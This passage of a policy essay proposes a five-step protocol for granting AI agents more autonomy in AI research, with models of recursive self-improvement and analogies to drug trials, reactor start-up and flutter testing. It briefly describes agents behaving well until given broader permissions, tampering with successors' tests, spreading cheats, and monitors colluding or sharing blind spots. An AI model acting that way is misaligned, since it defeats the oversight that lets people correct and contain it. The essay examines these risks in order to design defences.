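The protocol's steps are ordered by which decisions people hand over to AI, as in other rankings of automated research. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese column, proposes five regulatory classes. Ordinary assistance would need no extra rules, AI that forms its own hypotheses would face mandatory outside tests, and nobody could develop complete self-improvement without supervision. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a similar scale by 35 researchers, from AI that carries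 out upgrades people designed to AI that redesigns the improvement process itself. A laboratory could use either scale to rank its permissions, but it would still have to decide how long to stay at each level and when to return to a lower one.

### Five steps for an imaginary laboratory

| Step | Dose: what agents may do | Entry evidence | Sentinel | Window | What stops it | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
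| 1 | Run experiments that people have specified | At most 2 dose-limiting events in 630 test runs | One project | 3 weeks | An agent exceeds its permission | Internal safety committee |
| 2 | Design experiments on questions that people set | The same test, with whole teams | One team | 4 weeks | As in step 1, or cheating spreads between agents | Internal safety committee |
| 3 | Choose questions and launch small training runs | 3,000 clean test runs, and reviewers catch 90% of planted faults | One team on its own cluster | 6 weeks | As in step 2, or reviewers catch under 80% of planted faults | Internal safety committee |
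| 4 | Propose changes to the next model's training, which people approve one by one | Small models trained with and without such changes behave alike | Changes to one small model | 8 weeks | A hidden change, or much faster progress than predicted | Outside panel |
| 5 | Make such changes themselves, within set limits | The panel agrees that barriers would contain a failure | One small model that agents train | 12 weeks | Any dose-limiting event | Outside panel |

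Every step begins with two weeks of tests in a sealed copy of the laboratory's systems. The sentinel then gets the new permission for a week, alongside a control that keeps the old one. If nothing goes wrong, five more projects get the new permission for the observation window, and the other 34 get it only after the window closes. A step therefore takes three weeks longer than its window.

At every step, the agents can act only through a single gateway, as Ginns and colleagues propose. The gateway is ordinary software, not an AI model. It records every action, allows only operations people approved beforehand, and can stop an action immediately. An agent cannot propose one action and then run another.

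A more cautious laboratory would start each new model at step 1, but going through all the steps would take 48 weeks, and newer models would arrive long before then. In this example, a new model inherits the steps its predecessor completed if it passes their tests in its first two weeks and people approve it. This is a serious compromise. A drug sponsor with a new compound has to choose a new low starting dose, however well the last compound did.

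### A steady run and an accelerating run

Suppose each new model is one capability level above the last, meaning it can complete tasks twice as long. In the steady run, a new model arrives every 16 weeks, close to the four-month doubling that Anthropic reports. In the accelerating run, each completed step speeds up research enough to shorten the wait for the next model by a quarter. The laboratory takes one new step with each model and uses any spare weeks to look for slow harms.

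| Step | Weeks it needs | Steady run: start | Steady run: weeks to next model | Accelerating run: start | Accelerating run: weeks to next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Week 0 | 16 | Week 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 | Week 16 | 16 | Week 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | Week 32 | 16 | Week 28 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | Week 48 | 16 | Week 37 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 15 | Week 64 | 16 | – | – |

In the steady run, the window for every step fits between one capability level and the next. Step 5 ends in week 79, a week before the next model arrives. In the accelerating run, step 3 ends on the day the next model is ready. Step 4 runs until week 48, but another model is ready in week 44, and from then on the windows no longer fit.

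This result depends on the assumption that each step shortens the wait by a quarter. If the reduction were less than 12%, step 4 would still fit. Step 5 has so little room that even a 2% reduction at each step would be too much.

OpenAI's framework might stop such a run. According to The Rundown AI, it calls for halting further development at its Critical threshold until the company has defined suitable safeguards. One sign of that threshold is model generations improving in a fifth of the time equivalent work took in 2024. If one level took seven months then, a fifth of that is about six weeks. The wait in the accelerating run is still 6.75 weeks when step 4 fails, so the laboratory would run out of time to observe its agents slightly before the halt applied.

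The laboratory can calculate beforehand that step 4 won't fit, though, because extending step 3 to all 40 projects cuts the wait to 6.75 weeks. It can then freeze the model, take smaller steps or stop.

Freezing the model for step 4 keeps its successor out of research for a little over four weeks, which may be as long as a leading company's whole lead. Step 5 is much harder because it needs 15 weeks, and new models would by then arrive about every five. If training continued at that pace, the newest model by the end of the step could complete tasks eight times as long as the frozen one could, and switching to it would be the largest increase in the protocol.

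A freeze also has to cover more than the model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) lists several systems that improve themselves by changing prompts, tools, memory or control flow while the model stays the same. In one of them, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the software around an inner research agent and keeps the changes that survive held-out benchmarks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds better data and a division of labour among agents as routes to recursive improvement.

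Smaller steps would delay the failure but not prevent it. If the laboratory halved every step, each smaller step would shorten the wait by about 13%. But the windows could not shrink, because slow harms would take just as long to appear. The windows would stop fitting at week 69 instead of week 44.

If the laboratory stopped at step 3, it would keep the speed it had already gained, and models would still arrive every 6.75 weeks. To return to nine weeks, it would also have to withdraw step 3 from most projects. The best plan is probably to freeze the model for step 4 and not start step 5 unless competitors have to wait too.

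### The dose raises itself

The accelerating run fails because permitting AI research at one stage can make the AI more capable at the next, whereas a drug does not strengthen its own next dose. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's account of one such case, in which early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex were good enough for the team to use them to improve the training of later versions.

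Whether such gains build on each other or fade depends on three quantities in a model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. The gain *a* is how much better AI raises the productivity of later research. The closure χ is the share of that gain that gets through testing, training and deployment into a successor. The hardness σ is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. Together they give a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

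R = χa / σ

A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and to a smaller one if R is below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ starts at 2, so R starts at 0.75. As AI improves, χ rises to 0.88 and σ to 2.5, which raises R to about 1.06. Later, research gets so hard that R falls below 1 again.

Steps 4 and 5 matter so much because they raise χ. Human approval at step 4 keeps χ low only if people reject changes or review them slowly. Burtsev notes that χ can be high even with many people involved, as long as they evaluate and integrate AI's work efficiently. Faster review, which a laboratory would normally welcome, therefore strengthens the feedback.

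A laboratory could also pass R = 1 without noticing, because growth just above that point looks like ordinary acceleration. Fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1, since more compute or staff can produce it too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that greater AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is therefore compatible with either of the two runs.

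In Burtsev's scenarios, the time to react between artificial general intelligence and superintelligence is 72 years without feedback, about 12 years with *a* at 3, and 0.45 years (23 weeks) with *a* at 15. The last is shorter than the 26 weeks that steps 4 and 5 alone need. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, not to make forecasts, and existing data do not identify any of the three quantities.

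The best response to a dose that raises itself is to measure it again during the window, as doctors measure drug levels in the blood. The laboratory could give its agents a similar set of sealed research tasks every week. If they completed 25% more than at the start, the dose would have risen, and the laboratory would have to restart the window. This test would detect better tools and notes as well as a better model, though it could miss improvements that help only on real projects.

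In the accelerating run, the laboratory might have to restart a window several times. Repeated restarts would be inconvenient, but they would show that the agents were improving too fast to study at a fixed dose.

### The other ways it could fail

#### Nobody can withdraw a discovery

The body eventually clears most drugs, but withdrawing agents' permission doesn't remove what they have discovered. If they find a cheaper way to train models during step 3, staff may take the method to competitors, or competitors may find it themselves. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment because of this risk.

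Sharing can also create feedback that no laboratory has alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, and each gains a further 0.4 from the other's improvements. In Burtsev's model, their combined R is 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass back and forth, even though each laboratory's R would be below 1 on its own.

The laboratory could withhold results that speed up AI development until the window closes, even from its own other projects, because no stopping rule can take back a powerful method once others have it. It would still share warnings and most safety findings.

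#### A catastrophe leaves no second cohort

If one agent caused an irreversible catastrophe, there might be no later cohort to protect, however long the observation windows were.

Faster development would also raise the risk per year, even if a company tested each model as carefully as before and each model were equally safe. Suppose every new model has a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe. The risk is about 3% a year with a new model every 16 weeks, and about 7% with one every 6.75 weeks.

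The gateway is a better defence than the escalation rule here, because it can block an action that no test predicted. For step 5, the outside panel should ask what would happen if the agents tried to cause as much damage as possible. If the panel cannot show that the barriers would hold, the laboratory should not take the step. The objection still refutes any claim that staged escalation alone could make step 5 safe.

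#### The agents may work against the test

Patients may hide symptoms to stay in a trial, but their cancer doesn't change its behavior in order to affect the result. A capable AI agent might behave well only until it gets broader permissions, and at steps 4 and 5 it might also influence the tests that its successor will take.

Pesce would let agents make tests stricter automatically, but only a person could make a test easier, and the agents could not change the program that checks their work. Ideally, that program would check mathematical proofs, because a proof checker accepts a proof if and only if it is valid.

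This is a good rule, but proof checking is less secure in practice than it sounds, as Google DeepMind's cheating swarm showed. Pesce acknowledges that agents can still attack the assumptions around a proof checker. Most AI research also has no proof to check; for example, nobody can prove that a model will behave well in situations its developers never considered.

Ginns and colleagues would therefore use two AI monitors. One would come from the same developer as the research model, since only a similarly capable model could check everything. The other would come from a different developer and would also have to approve every non-routine action, because the first might share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. This should help, but models from different developers can share a weakness, as the recreation of Mythos 5's attacks showed. If the two monitors do, the second approval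 would add little evidence.

#### The laboratory is already halfway up

Companies did not start at step 1 under a protocol. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, and that more than 90% of the work was at or above the level at which AI collaborates with people. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports that an OpenAI employee described largely automated training of experimental models, with AI running experiments under human direction. That resembles step 1 or 2, while the use of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve its own later versions comes close to step 4, so one company can be on several steps at once.

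The imaginary laboratory could list every existing permission, assign each to a step and treat them all as unproven. It could then move one randomly chosen project back to step 1 for comparison. This would slow one project in 40 somewhat, but it would help show which faults came with the extra autonomy.

The greater difficulty is that people may already understand too little to judge the comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* suggests a critical level of human understanding below which oversight is no longer meaningful. Before any increase in dose, staff should have to explain a sample of recent results without help from AI. If they can't, the laboratory should reduce the dose until they can, even if no agent has misbehaved.

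### What a reactor start-up adds

Nuclear engineers have dealt for decades with self-amplifying processes, which drug trials were not designed to handle. Researchers have already adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation to manage AI risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites examples.

In a nuclear reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms. The reactor is critical when this chain reaction just sustains itself. Operators approach that point by withdrawing, in small steps, the control rods that absorb neutrons. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, explains that many procedures require operators to wait after each step until the neutron count settles. This usually takes a minute or two, but longer as the reactor gets closer to criticality. In the accelerating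 run, by contrast, the time available for observation shrinks as the feedback gets stronger.

Operators can also predict the critical point before they reach it. They divide the original neutron count by the current one, and this ratio falls from 1 towards zero as the reactor approaches criticality. In an example from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication*, the count is 50 per second at the start, 55 after two inches of rod withdrawal, 67 after four and 500 after twelve. The ratios are 1, 0.909, 0.746 and 0.1. Extending the line to zero puts criticality at about 13 inches. The first two readings alone would have put it at 22, so an operator who relied on them could have withdrawn the rods far past the critical point.

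The imaginary laboratory could plot the weeks between its models in the same way. By week 28 of the accelerating run, it has seen waits of 16 and 12 weeks. A straight line predicts that the next wait will be eight weeks, which is too short for step 3. The actual wait is nine weeks, so the prediction is cautious here, but a straight line would overestimate the next wait if the waits began to shrink faster.

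That uncertainty is a reason not to rely on the forecast alone. *Approach to Critical* (2004), a reactor training text, warns that such estimates cannot replace a cautious start-up that does not depend on them.

After a long shutdown, a reactor may have too few neutrons for its instruments to detect, so many reactors contain an artificial neutron source. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* explains that without one, operators might withdraw the rods past the critical point before the instruments registered anything. Planted faults could serve the same purpose in AI research. If a monitor reports none of them, the laboratory learns that the monitor is broken and that the lack of reports is not evidence that the agents are safe.

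#### Pesce's delayed neutrons

Pesce's July 2026 argument is about how fast people can respond. Delayed neutrons keep a reactor slow enough to control only while the chain reaction depends on them. If the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, the reactor is prompt critical. Each generation then takes well under a thousandth of a second, and control rods can't act in time. On the standard account, this happened in the last second before the Chernobyl explosion.

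Pesce sees similar delays in AI development. Training a model takes months, building a chip factory takes three to four years, and people have to approve changes. Some of these delays are shrinking, partly because competition rewards companies that remove approvals. Pesce would have insurers ask how many months pass between a system's generations and how many people must approve its next version. A system that retrained continuously without approvals would be uninsurable.

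Burtsev's mathematics supports the emphasis on delay. When R is above 1, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle. If R is 1.5, the gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 over one 16-week cycle, but it could grow about fivefold over four four-week cycles in the same period. Delay only slows the growth. To stop it, the laboratory has to bring R below 1, for example by letting fewer of the agents' changes into the next model.

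The comparison has limits. Delayed neutrons come from physics, whereas a company can remove a signature whenever it likes, as Pesce acknowledges. Insurance also cannot constrain a company or government that does not buy it. Reactor engineers know which quantity has to reach 1 and can measure it in minutes, but nobody can yet measure R for an AI company.

### What flight testing adds

Above a certain speed, which designers can calculate only roughly, airflow can strengthen a vibration in an aircraft's wings or tail until the structure breaks. Engineers call this flutter. In the early years of aviation, crews flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to show that it was stable. In 1935, the German engineer von Schlippe introduced the more careful method of deliberately shaking the aircraft at increasing speeds and plotting how strongly it vibrated.

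Test crews still expand an aircraft's envelope, the range of conditions in which it is safe to fly, in steps. They hold a steady speed, measure the vibrations and decide whether to go faster. Methods that rely only on flight data predict flutter poorly at low speeds but become accurate near the limit. The flutterometer, a tool that combines flight data with a model of the aircraft, gives a cautious estimate from the start but stays too cautious later. Tech Briefs describes combining the two approaches by relying on the flutterometer until the aircraft nears the predicted limit, then relying more on flight data.

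An AI laboratory could take the same approach. At step 1 it has little evidence about steps 4 and 5, so it should begin with pessimistic assumptions about feedback. It could then give its own measurements more weight as they accumulate. But slowing an aircraft that nears its limit will usually make the vibration fade, while a laboratory that reduces its agents' permissions keeps what they discovered.

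Deliberately disturbing the system may be the most useful idea to borrow. In drug trials, researchers mostly wait for harm to appear, whereas in a flutter test, engineers introduce a small disturbance and measure how quickly it dies away. Vaid's experiments on AI agents did something close to this by planting one cheat in a network. The cheating spread over the next few rounds but stopped when the agents moved to a new problem.

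Before each step, the laboratory could repeat this test in a sealed copy of its systems by introducing a harmless cheat or a small error in shared code. If the fault spread further or took longer to disappear than at the previous step, the agents would be getting closer to instability, and the laboratory could refuse the increase before any real project went wrong.
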